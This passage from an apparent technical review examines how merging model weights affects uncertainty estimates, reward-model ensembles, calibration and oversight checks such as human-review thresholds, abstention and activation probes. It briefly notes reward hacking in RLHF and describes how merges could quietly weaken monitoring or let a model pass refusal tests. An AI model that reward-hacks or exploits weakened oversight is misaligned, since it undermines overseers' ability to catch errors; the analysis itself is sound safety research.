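where $c$ is the average score over the responses to the prompt, giving more weight to those with low variance. Suppose two responses score 3 and 5. If both have a variance of 1, then $c = 4$ and the signals are −1 and +1. If the higher score has a variance of 9, then $c = 3.2$ and the signals are −0.2 and +0.2. The policy still moves towards the response with the higher score, but only a fifth as strongly.

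Banerjee and colleagues tested this on two language models with an ensemble of 20 reward models. The next table shows the risk at the tightest and loosest limits on how far the policy could move.

| Policy and limit | Plain PPO | Variance subtracted, $w = 0.1$ | Divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, tightest | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, loosest | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
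| Qwen2.5-7B, tightest | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, loosest | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

Subtracting the variance barely changed the risk, but dividing by it cut the risk for Qwen2.5-7B by a factor of 4 to 14. This is the best evidence that averaging reward models discards something useful. Even a signal that tracks error only weakly can be useful for deciding how strongly to update, and a single merged score provides no $\sigma^2$ to divide by. However, the risk measures how often a policy fails to improve, not how much it improves, so a method that makes safer but smaller gains would score well.

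### Other ways to estimate reward uncertainty

Separately trained reward models are not the only source of an uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four cheaper methods, all of which start from one pre-trained language model:

- an ensemble of small scoring networks that share the language model's features
- an ensemble of low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights
- dropout at run time, which switches off random neurons and measures how much the score changes
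- a Bayesian final layer, which estimates uncertainty from how unusual a response's features are

Some other reward models output a variance of their own.

Each method gives a response a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define an interval from $r - \beta u$ to $r + \beta u$, where $\beta$ sets the width. The study treats a preference as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. In the five-score example, with $\beta = 1$ and $u$ as the sample standard deviation, A's interval runs from 1.93 to 2.07 and B's from −2.18 to 6.18. They overlap, so the ensemble has no confident preference. A good method has many confident preferences that are correct and few that are wrong, and the study combines the two rates into one ranking score.

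The Bayesian final layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on one of the three preference datasets. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the language model's features fixed did much better when the model had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence. According to the study, researchers also often forget to centre the scores, which lets offsets inflate the spread. This may have happened in the ten-model experiment.

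These findings suggest that a poor disagreement signal in one study isn't enough to decide between merging and ensembling, because a better base model might have given a better signal. But the findings come from a study that tested neither merged reward models nor reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether a more accurate estimate of uncertainty leads to a better policy.

### Later comparisons of merging and ensembles

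Direct tests of WARM against larger ensembles are scarce. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, using both as baselines for its own method, EPPO. EPPO penalises the policy for a change in its final layer that tends to accompany reward hacking. GPT-4 compared EPPO's responses with those of Llama3-8B policies trained in other ways. Each entry in the next table is EPPO's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, so a lower number means a stronger opponent.

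| Opponent's reward | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm instructions | TL;DR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 | 62 |
| Ensemble, mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 46 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 | 36 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 | 36 |
| WARM | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 | 35 |

WARM did better than mean scoring on all four tests. If merging only approximated the mean, the two should have performed about the same, so this result fits the idea that merging also discards some noise. Against each of the cautious rules, WARM did better on two tests and worse on two, and the averages are almost equal. By this measure, a policy trained with a merged reward model was about as good as one trained with an ensemble that penalised disagreement.

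GPT-4 never compared WARM's responses with the ensembles', so the comparison is indirect. A policy can lose to EPPO by a smaller margin than a second policy does and still lose to the second policy. The differences between WARM and the cautious rules also vary so much from test to test that the near-equal averages could be a coincidence. None of the ensembles divided the reward by its variance, which was the most effective use of disagreement in Banerjee's experiments.

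A more informative experiment would train one set of reward models, use them both merged and as an ensemble, and compare the resulting policies. It should include division by the variance and an ensemble whose members were pre-trained separately, because disagreement has been most useful under those conditions.

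## Which oversight methods would a merge weaken?

A merge most threatens checks that compare a model's confidence with a fixed threshold, because engineers can easily keep using the old threshold after the model's confidence has changed. It also ends any check the developer was running that depends on disagreement between separately trained models. Developers do release merged models, including models with safety training, but they judge the merges mostly by benchmark scores, so much of the case that merging weakens oversight is based on inference.

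### Where developers use merging

Several developers describe merging as an ordinary step in building a language model. The base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints from pre-training, with more weight on the later ones. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a released model that merges three runs, which continued from the same checkpoint with different data orders and learning rates. The merged model solved more problems on MATH-500, a mathematics test, than any of the three runs or the checkpoint they started from. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), by contrast, describes a team that compared 22 merged checkpoints with its best ordinary one on the usual benchmarks and kept the ordinary one.

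Developers also merge models used to train or judge other models. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models among Gemma 3's training signals. *Prometheus 2* (2024) presents an open judge model, built by merging weights, that evaluates other models' responses. *HM3* (2024) merges a classifier for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, with one for hate speech. However, merging isn't a documented step for the best-known open content classifiers. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard only as fine-tuned versions of existing language models.

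*Command A* (2025), from the company Cohere, gives the fullest account. Separate teams trained experts in areas such as code, mathematics and safety, all starting from one instruction-following model. Engineers averaged the experts' weights after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference tuning, searching by hand for good merge coefficients. Merging lowered the experts' scores by only 1.8% on average. Cohere used about 500 metrics to guide the final model, and the benchmarks listed in the report cover knowledge, tool use, languages, code, mathematics, safety and long documents, but not calibration. Published calibration figures from before and after a merge are hard to find for any released model.

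### Safety merges and their results

Cohere used example answers to train its safety expert to refuse harmful requests, and preference pairs to train it to avoid needless refusals. After merging this expert with the others, Cohere polished the merged model with more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It found that polishing had the biggest effect on safety. The final model gave safe responses to 70.4% of prompts designed to elicit harmful ones, compared with 80.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it refused 1.1%. These figures combine the effects of merging and polishing. They also measure the model's responses, not its confidence, and a model can refuse the right requests even if its confidence is a poor guide to borderline cases.

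A merged content classifier gives a cleaner comparison. In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to detect prompts that break a safety policy, some on a single policy and others on many. A search program then merged up to six of them. In each of up to 50 rounds, it drew random merge coefficients, built the merged classifier and scored it on held-out data. Later rounds favoured coefficients similar to those that had scored well. The score was F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags.

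| Test and starting model | One policy | Many policies | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven public datasets, multilingual E5 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Public datasets, RoBERTa | 57.9 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Four expert-labelled sets | 87.3 | 88.5 | 89.5 |

Merging raised the F1 of the classifier trained on many policies by at most one point. F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each prompt's score falls. If the threshold is 50%, a merge that doubled every logit would have the same F1, since no score would cross from one side to the other. Searching for the merge with the highest F1 therefore doesn't favor a classifier whose 70% scores are correct 70% of the time.

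Khan and colleagues report the missing calibration figures, though for a research model, Laya. They trained one of their four specialist versions of it on texts with an injected instruction naming a wrong answer, then tested that version on 106 texts with new injections.

| Model | Accuracy under injection | General accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fine-tune | 86.8% | 92.6% | 0.040 |
| Average of four specialists | 90.6% | 94.3% | 0.026 |
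| Full sum of four task vectors | 84.9% | 83.6% | 0.103 |

The injection specialist reached 95.3%, so averaging kept a little under half of the specialist's gain in protection. The full sum did worse than the model with no protection, but by only two texts. Averaging appeared to improve calibration, but the difference may be noise, because two models that Khan and colleagues trained on all the data, differing only in random seed, had ECEs of 0.050 and 0.014. The full sum's ECE of 0.103 is well above both.

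Other safety merges aim to protect an existing model from later changes. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) merges a fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from, and reports that this restores safety without extra safety data. *SafeMERGE* (2025) trains versions of a safety-tuned model on 100 to 2,500 safety examples, keeps the one with the least harmful output, and merges it in at selected layers. It matters which model is merged in, since Hu and colleagues found that mixing in the base model lowered a tuned model's ToxiGen score.

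### Which signal each method needs

Oversight methods use different signals of uncertainty, so a single merge may damage one method and leave another intact.

| Oversight method | Signal it needs | How a merge could weaken it | Evidence from merged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending doubtful cases to people | Calibration for a fixed threshold, and confidence ranking | Reviewers get too few cases, too many, or the wrong ones | Direct for calibration, which can improve or worsen |
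| Abstaining from an answer | Confidence ranking | The model withholds good answers and gives bad ones | Direct but limited, with changes in both directions |
| Choosing what to label next | Disagreement | Only one model remains to consult | The loss is certain, but its practical cost is an inference |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Disagreement or confidence ranking | The model is confident on inputs unlike its training data | Mostly inference, because studies report accuracy |
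| Reading confidence from activations | Stable representations | A detector trained before the merge misreads the new model | Inference from tests of other properties |

### A review threshold at 80% confidence

Fixed thresholds are common. Moderation services such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Azure Content Safety compute a risk score for each output and compare it with a preset threshold, according to *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025). A threshold can also determine which answers a person checks.

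Suppose a network sorts 1,000 mushroom photographs into edible and poisonous, and a person reviews every answer below 80% confidence. The network gives 700 answers at 95% confidence, 200 at 75% and 100 at 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, so it makes 35, 50 and 40 mistakes in the three groups, or 125 in total. The reviewer sees 300 photographs and catches 90 mistakes.

Suppose an engineer replaces the network with a merged one that gives the same answers but doubles every logit. With two options, this squares the odds. An answer at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, rises to 90%, or 9 to 1, and no longer reaches the reviewer. An answer at 60% rises only to 69% and still does. The reviewer now sees 100 photographs and catches 40 mistakes. This is easy to fix. The old threshold of 4 to 1 corresponds to 16 to 1 in the merged network, so raising the threshold to 94.1% sends the reviewer the same 300 photographs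 as before. Keeping the old threshold and dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 has the same effect.

A different merge might keep the original split of 700 answers at 95% confidence, 200 at 75% and 100 at 60%, and still make 125 mistakes, but make 85 of them at 95%, 25 at 75% and 15 at 60%. The reviewer would still see the 300 photographs with answers below 95%, and would catch 40 mistakes. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the other 700 answers all have the same confidence, so any threshold would either leave all of them out or send all 1,000 photographs for review.

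| Network and threshold | Photographs reviewed | Mistakes caught | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 80% | 300 | 90 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Logits doubled, 80% | 100 | 40 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Logits doubled, 94.1% | 300 | 90 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Ranking changed, 80% | 300 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

All the networks are 87.5% accurate, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy would see no difference between them. ECE rises after both merges and doesn't show which one a new threshold can repair, but AUROC does. In the first case, a reviewer would probably also notice that two-thirds of the queue had vanished, but in the second case the queue looks normal.

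The Laya experiments show that an inherited temperature can fit a merged model badly. Khan and colleagues kept the general fine-tune's temperature for every merged model, to measure what a user would get by merging and deploying. The model halfway between Laya's original weights and the general fine-tune was only three points less accurate than the fine-tune (89.6% against 92.6%), but its ECE was four times as high (0.168 against 0.040). The halfway model was probably underconfident, since a model that is nearly 90% accurate has little room to be overconfident on average. If so, sending reviewers every answer with confidence below 80% would send them many correct answers. A new temperature might correct most of this, and Khan and colleagues note that their figures describe merges before any recalibration.

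A well-chosen threshold doesn't stop a merge from changing the model's answers. The average of four specialists gave a different answer from the general fine-tune on 8.8% of test questions, and the full sum did so on 24.1%. Reviewers who had learned which kinds of cases the old model got wrong might therefore check the wrong cases.

### Abstaining from an answer

A system that withholds its least certain tenth of answers depends on how the model ranks its answers by confidence, so overconfidence alone doesn't harm it. Merging can improve or worsen that ranking. Zhu and colleagues improved it by averaging checkpoints from one training run. Yeom and colleagues merged a tuned Qwen model with its base, giving the base most of the weight, and the ranking worsened even though calibration improved. Someone who checked only ECE would have wrongly concluded that the Qwen merge was safer for abstention.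 *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting abstention rates, AUROC and ECE separately, and by splitting the results by question difficulty. It doesn't concern merging, but the same design would suit a test of merged models.

Some models, such as Laya, don't use their confidence in an answer to determine whether to give it. Laya has a separate output that estimates the probability that it should respond. A merge changes the weights behind this output too, but Khan and colleagues measure only the answers, so the effect on abstention is unknown. Cohere tested abstention in Command A by asking questions about company documents that sometimes didn't contain the answer. The model handled 96% of the answerable questions and 91% of the unanswerable ones correctly. This is evidence that a model built partly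 by merging can still decline to answer. However, Cohere ran the test after polishing, and recognising that a document lacks an answer is easier than recognising that one's own answer is wrong.

### Choosing what to label and detecting unfamiliar inputs

When labels are expensive, developers can train several models and ask people to label the examples on which the models disagree most. Developers who keep only the merged model can't measure this disagreement. They can instead choose the examples on which the merged model is least confident, but some of these will be ambiguous, and training on their labels would improve the model little.

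How much this loss matters depends on how useful the disagreement was. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) found in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* that identically trained reward models can disagree widely. But when Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which comparisons to label, it worked no better than choosing at random. Their reward models shared their pre-training, as models usually must to be merged, so the loss may matter little for labelling.

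Developers can record how much copies that differ only in seed disagree before merging them. For Command A's code expert, Cohere trained several copies with different seeds and merged the best two or three. Comparing the copies' answers before the merge would have shown where they disagreed, with no further training.

Unfamiliar inputs are a more serious concern because separate models tend to disagree most on them. A single model can still flag these inputs if its confidence falls, but merging studies rarely check whether it does. Khan and colleagues tested their models on customer-service tickets that mixed two languages, such as Hindi and English. The general fine-tune was 96.2% accurate, the average of four specialists 95.5% and the full sum 89.1%. On general-knowledge questions from public benchmarks, the general fine-tune was only 36.5% accurate and the average 36.2%. A warning would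 have been most valuable on this second test, because both models were wrong on nearly two-thirds of the questions. The published accuracies don't show whether the models' average confidence there was 40%, which would be a good warning, or 90%, which would be a dangerous failure.

### Reading confidence from internal activations

Researchers can also look for signs of doubt inside a model. They record its activations, the numbers that pass between layers, and train a simple classifier called a probe to predict from them whether an answer is right. Probes are attractive when a model's stated confidence is unreliable, but a probe works only while the model represents the relevant information as it did when the probe was trained.

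Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, studied how merging affects such information. They used five methods to merge an instruction-tuned, 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with versions adapted to mathematics or code. They trained linear probes on the last layer of each parent and merged model to detect linguistic properties, across more than 160 tasks covering word structure, sentence structure, meaning, reasoning and discourse. They also ran five standard benchmarks.

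The merged models mostly scored between their parents or below both on the benchmarks, but probes for word and sentence structure often did better on a merged model's activations than on either parent's. This gain was clearest for merges with the mathematics model. Probe results and benchmark scores were only weakly correlated, even for word and sentence structure, where the correlations were strongest (0.14 to 0.33). A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a merge has preserved the information a probe needs.

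Sigrist and Waldis trained new probes for each model, so their study doesn't establish that an existing probe would still be accurate after a merge. Suppose a probe multiplies two activations by weights of 1 and 0 and passes the sum through the logistic function $\sigma$. For one answer, the activations are 2.2 and 0, so the probe gives a probability of 0.90 that the answer is right. If a merge rotates this pattern by 60 degrees, the activations become 1.1 and 1.9, and the old probe gives 0.75. A new probe with weights of 0.5 and 0.87 would give 0.90 again, because the merged model still has all the information.

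Cohere's experience makes such a change plausible. A few steps of fine-tuning at a low learning rate raised many of the merged model's scores to or above those of the experts. Cohere attributes this to merging, which it says combines abilities but leaves their internal encodings slightly misaligned. If so, a probe trained on one of the experts might also be misaligned with the merged model. This remains an inference, since neither study tested a probe for confidence. Researchers could easily test it directly by training a probe on a parent model, applying it unchanged to the merged model, and comparing its AUROC with that of a probe newly trained on the merged model.

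### Would anyone notice?

A loss of uncertainty could go unnoticed for several reasons. A merged model has the same architecture and file format as its parents, so it loads into the same software with the same stored temperature and threshold, and produces no error message. Developers choose among candidate merges by accuracy or F1, which can stay the same while confidence changes completely, as the mushroom example showed. With Laya, for example, among the TIES merges built on the general fine-tune, the one that kept the most of the specialists' gains was also the worst calibrated. Cohere also points out that merging takes few resources but evaluating each candidate takes many. A developer with hundreds of metrics to check has little incentive to add another that customers don't ask about.

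A merge can also make refusal tests a less reliable check on whether a model recognises harmful requests. Khan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Choudhary and colleagues, who merged a model fine-tuned to classify harmful requests with one fine-tuned to refuse them. The model with the larger weight changes dominated the merge. If the refusing model dominates, the merged model could pass a refusal test despite having become worse at judging what is harmful.

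The best reply is that many developers never used these signals. Replacing a single fine-tuned model with a merged one removes no disagreement from the deployed system, because a single model provides none. Most of the well-known open content classifiers are single models. Cohere kept several models when it wanted several judgments. It used ensembles to help label training data for its reward model and a jury of language models to compare the safety of responses, and the jury agreed with people 77.7% of the time. Disagreement was also a weak signal in the tests on reward models, so losing it may matter less than the theory suggests. And the average of Laya's specialists was, if anything, better calibrated than the general fine-tune.

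This reply is convincing about disagreement, except where a merge replaces an ensemble that someone was using. In the Laya experiments, an ensemble of the four specialists had an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.026 for the model made by averaging their weights, but the ensemble needed four times as much computation per question. The reply is much weaker for thresholds and probes, which work on single models, and engineers do use thresholds in deployed systems. Replacing a single model with a merged one can break either, even if nobody had considered running an ensemble.

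## How can uncertainty be kept or restored after merging?

Temperature scaling requires the least computation of the remedies, but it corrects only the overall level of a merged model's confidence. It leaves the ranking of answers almost unchanged and can't recover how far the original models disagreed. Recovering any of that disagreement requires information from before the merge, such as the original models themselves or a record of how their weights varied, and usually more computation per input.

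### Fitting a new temperature

A temperature fitted to a parent model can be badly wrong for the merged model, as it was for Laya, so the merged model needs its own. It should be fitted on labelled examples that were not used to train the merged model or choose its merge coefficients. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in about ten search steps, which took a fraction of a second. With 5,000 labelled images, they lowered the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013. Fitting a full matrix of corrections to the same logits raised it to 0.255, because about 10,000 numbers had to be fitted from those 5,000 images.

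Fitting a single temperature takes far fewer labels. If a model choosing between two options gives every answer at 90% confidence and 70% are right, fitting the temperature amounts to estimating that 70%. The standard error of that estimate is 4.6 percentage points with 100 labelled examples and 1.4 with 1,000.

Yoshida and colleagues advise engineers to calibrate after merging, but a single temperature may not calibrate a merged model on every task. Suppose a merged model is 80% accurate on two tasks with two options each, with 90% confidence on one and 70% on the other. The best temperature for the pooled examples is about 1.25, which changes the confidences to 85% and 66%. ECE falls only from 0.100 to 0.095, and calibration on the second task gets worse. Separate temperatures of 1.59 and 0.61 would bring both confidences to 80%, but using them requires identifying which task each input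 belongs to.

Temperature scaling also assumes that the labelled examples resemble the inputs the model will see later. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) describes the method as sensitive to the model and the validation set, and as working poorly when the data change. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration in some newer families of networks worsens so slowly under such changes that the loss of accuracy probably matters more. A merged model could behave either way, so an engineer should measure its calibration on changed data too.

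### What a stored covariance adds

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, keep a summary of the spread that a weight average discards. Their method, SWAG, builds on stochastic weight averaging (SWA). While computing the average of a run's checkpoints, $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$, SWAG also records the variance of each weight, $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$, and the last $K$ checkpoints' deviations from the running average, which form the columns of a matrix $\hat D$. It then draws new sets of weights:

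$$\tilde\theta = \theta_{\text{SWA}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}\,z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D\,z_2$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are lists of independent standard normal numbers. The $z_1$ term varies each weight separately, and the $z_2$ term shifts all the weights together along directions they moved in during training. Each term contributes half the variance. The engineer runs every sampled network on the input and averages the probabilities.

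In the earlier example of linear mushroom networks, storing the variance distinguishes pairs that merging alone makes identical. Pairs with logits of +1 and +1, +4 and −2, and +11 and −9 all merged into a model with a probability of 0.73 for "edible". If an engineer also stores the sample variance of each pair's logits and draws new logits from a normal distribution with a mean of +1 and that variance, the average probabilities are about 0.73, 0.59 and 0.53.

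SWAG samples weights around the SWA average from the same training run, so comparing the two shows what the sampling adds. SWAG has to beat SWA to justify its extra computation, as *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2023) argues for language tasks. The next table gives ECEs from Maddox's experiments, with 30 samples for SWAG. In the last three rows, networks trained on CIFAR-10 classify images from STL-10, which has similar classes but different pictures.

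| Images and network | SWA | SWA with fitted temperature | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
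| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.061 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| STL-10, VGG-16 | 0.208 | 0.209 | 0.146 |
| STL-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| STL-10, WideResNet | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.102 |

SWAG was better calibrated than SWA in all but one case, with almost the same accuracy. On familiar images, though, a fitted temperature did better than SWAG in five of eight cases and took a thirtieth of the compute to run. The case for SWAG is stronger on STL-10, where the temperature hardly helped and SWAG removed 28% to 36% of the calibration error, though its remaining ECE, above 0.10, was still high.

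SWAG seems to change more than the level of confidence. It had a lower NLL than temperature-scaled SWA in seven of the eight familiar cases, including four in which its ECE was higher. Since accuracy was about equal, SWAG must have distributed its probabilities better in some other way, perhaps by ranking its answers better by confidence. This is an inference, because Maddox and colleagues don't report AUROC.

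They tested whether uncertainty separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained a WideResNet on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, ran it on all ten, and measured how far apart the entropies of its predictions were for the two groups. The separation was 3.14 for ordinary training, 1.68 for SWA and 3.31 for SWAG, so averaging the weights cut it by almost half, and sampling around the average restored it. The result comes from one architecture and one split of the classes, and the measure is sensitive to nearly empty bins, but few other experiments test a weight average on unfamiliar classes.

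The size of SWAG's covariance depends on the learning rate and may need adjusting. Maddox and colleagues got the best NLL for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 when they shrank the covariance to a half or a quarter of its original size. Recording how weights vary together did not always help. For PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, a version that kept only the separate variances had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.059 for full SWAG.

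SWAG can start from any pre-trained model, and an engineer could apply its formula to the members of a soup. But five members would give only four independent directions of variation, which may be too few. Maddox and colleagues used 10 for language models and 20 in one of their CIFAR-100 tests.

### Sampling from a merge of specialists

Models specialized for different tasks don't vary around a common solution, so their spread mostly reflects their different skills rather than uncertainty about an answer. *Reforge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead gets a distribution over merged weights by treating the merge as a regression problem.

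The method, ReForge, works on one weight matrix at a time. Let $U^{(t)}$ be the change that fine-tuning on task $t$ made to the matrix. The engineer runs 128 unlabelled images per task through that task's specialist and records the inputs $x$ that reach the matrix. The specialist's change contributes $y = U^{(t)}x$ to the output. ReForge looks for a single change $U$ that reproduces these contributions for all the tasks at once. With the inputs as the columns of $X$ and the contributions as the columns of $Y$, rescaled so that each task counts equally, the model is

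$$Y = UX + E$$

where $E$ is random noise with variance $1/\beta$. The prior is a normal distribution centred on $U^{(0)}$, the change given by an existing merge such as task arithmetic or ISO-CTS. The most probable $U$ is then

$$U_{\text{MAP}} = \bigl(YX^{\top} + \lambda U^{(0)}\bigr)\bigl(XX^{\top} + \lambda I\bigr)^{-1}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the existing merge holds the result in place. An automatic search chooses $\lambda$ and the scale of the changes for different parts of the network by accuracy on validation data. On the small vision transformer ViT-B/32, this raised ISO-CTS from 86.4% to 90.2% on eight tasks and from 77.6% to 82.8% on twenty.

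The regression also gives each row of $U$ a covariance:

$$\Sigma_{\text{row}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\bigl(XX^{\top} + \lambda I\bigr)^{-1}$$

If $\lambda = 0.01$ and the recorded inputs have a total squared size of 0.99 in one direction and zero in another, the variance is $1/\beta$ in the first direction and $100/\beta$ in the second. The sampled models therefore spread out more on an input that activates the layer in an unfamiliar way than on a familiar one.

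The formula contains $X$ but not $Y$. If two specialists respond to similar inputs in opposite ways, $U_{\text{MAP}}$ is a compromise between them, but the covariance is the same as if they had agreed. ReForge's spread therefore measures how unusual an input is to the layer and doesn't recover the original models' disagreement.

To test calibration, Li and colleagues drew ten merged models from the posterior and averaged their probabilities. Based on preliminary experiments, they sampled only the final MLP output matrix, one of the last weight matrices in the network, and kept every other matrix at its most probable value. For comparison, they drew ten models by adding independent random noise of equal variance to each weight of the same matrix. They then varied $\beta$ and the amount of noise and plotted the best combinations of accuracy and ECE that each method reached. Sampling from the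 posterior gave the better trade-off on both the 8-task and 20-task sets, with a clearer advantage on the 8-task set.

Because both methods added randomness to the same matrix and averaged the same number of predictions, the result is good evidence that the shape of the covariance matters, but weaker evidence of what an engineer would gain in practice. Li and colleagues didn't use validation data to choose any of the plotted settings, so the curves show the best results available to someone who had already seen the test answers. Li and colleagues also don't compare the samples with a temperature-scaled version of the most probable model, which takes less computation and often did better on the familiar images in Maddox's experiments.

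### Using uncertainty only to set the merge weights

Some methods estimate uncertainty about the weights but use it only to decide how to combine them. Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, take as their target the model one would get by training on all the datasets together. They show that a merge misses this target to the extent that the loss gradients at the target differ from those at the separate models. Approximating these differences from the curvature of each loss gives

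$$\hat\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\bar H^{-1}(H_0 + H_t)(\theta_t - \theta_0), \qquad \bar H = H_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t H_t$$

Here $H_t$ is the curvature of task $t$'s loss, $H_0$ expresses how strongly the weights should be kept near their values in the starting model, and $\alpha_t$ is a merge coefficient. High curvature means that the data determine a weight precisely, so the model with the higher curvature has more influence on that weight's merged value. In practice, Daheim and colleagues estimate the curvature of each weight from squared gradients.

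Suppose a single weight starts at 0. One model moves it to +1 with a curvature of 9, and another moves it to −1 with a curvature of 1. If $H_0$ and both coefficients are 1, task arithmetic leaves the weight at 0, while the formula gives $(10 - 2)/11 \approx 0.73$.

Daheim and colleagues prove that this merged model is the most probable point of an approximate posterior, a normal distribution with variance $\bar H^{-1}$. In the example, the variance is 1/11. If all three curvatures were ten times as large, the merged weight would still be 0.73, but the variance would be 1/110. The merged weight therefore depends on how certain the sources are relative to each other, not on how certain they are overall, so the variance cannot be recovered from the merged weights alone. An engineer could keep $\bar H$ and draw samples from the distribution, as in SWAG, but the published method returns a single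 set of weights, which runs as an ordinary network.

Daheim and colleagues report accuracy, toxicity and hallucination rates, which their method was built to improve, but no calibration error. When they merged four sentiment classifiers into a fifth, average accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 91.8% for task arithmetic with all coefficients at 1 and 95.0% for training on all the data. *Representation Surgery in Model Merging with Probabilistic Modeling*, by Wei, He and colleagues, also has a probabilistic part. It adds a module that draws a random correction to the merged model's features for each input. The module is meant to bring those features closer to those of the specialist models, and the spread of its corrections need not match the chance of a wrong answer.

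### Reward models that output a variance

Instead of recovering uncertainty from weights, developers can train a model to output it. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give a reward model two output layers, one for the mean score $\mu$ of a response and one for the logarithm of its standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that response $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is then an average over both distributions:

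$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \int \sigma_{\text{logistic}}(z)\ \mathcal N\bigl(z;\ \mu_1-\mu_2,\ \sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2\bigr)\,dz$$

In PURM, if two responses' mean rewards differ by 2, the probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred is 0.88 when both standard deviations are zero and about 0.73 when both are 2. The method needs no extra labels, because training on ordinary preference pairs lowers the variance where the model orders a pair correctly and raises it where the model is wrong.

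PURM doesn't use $\sigma$ directly as its uncertainty, because a given spread matters less when scores lie far apart. It uses the average overlap between a response's score distribution and those of many other responses:

$$\text{overlap} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{s^2}}\; e^{-d^2/(4s^2)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two mean scores and $s^2$ is the sum of the two variances. When the means are 2 apart, the overlap is 0.61 if both standard deviations are 1 and 0.88 if both are 2. Sun and colleagues subtract a multiple of this uncertainty from the mean score during reinforcement learning.

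They compared PURM with ensembles of five reward models, which cost five times as much to run. PURM's accuracy on RewardBench was 84.2%, between the single reward model's 82.9% and the 84.8% of an ensemble that averages scores. The trained policies then competed against GPT-4o, with a smaller OpenAI model as the judge:

| Reward during training | Highest win rate | Steps before performance fell |
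|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 50.3% | 896 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

PURM's uncertainty also rose on mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese or Japanese, while the ensembles' uncertainty stayed about level. This comparison partly reflects the choice of measure. Sun and colleagues used the standard deviation of the ensemble's raw scores, which includes the offsets unrelated to quality. PURM has a related weakness, because it compares responses to different prompts, but its training loss doesn't fix the offset between one prompt's scores and another's.

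Sun and colleagues don't test whether this output survives merging, and a simple case gives reason for caution. Suppose two such models score a response at +4 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If both outputs are linear in the weights, averaging the weights gives a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 1. An equal mixture of the two models' predictions has the same mean, but its variance is 1 + 9 = 10 because it includes the difference between their means, so its standard deviation is about 3.2. Merging here keeps the uncertainty that each model reports but loses the uncertainty that comes from their disagreement.

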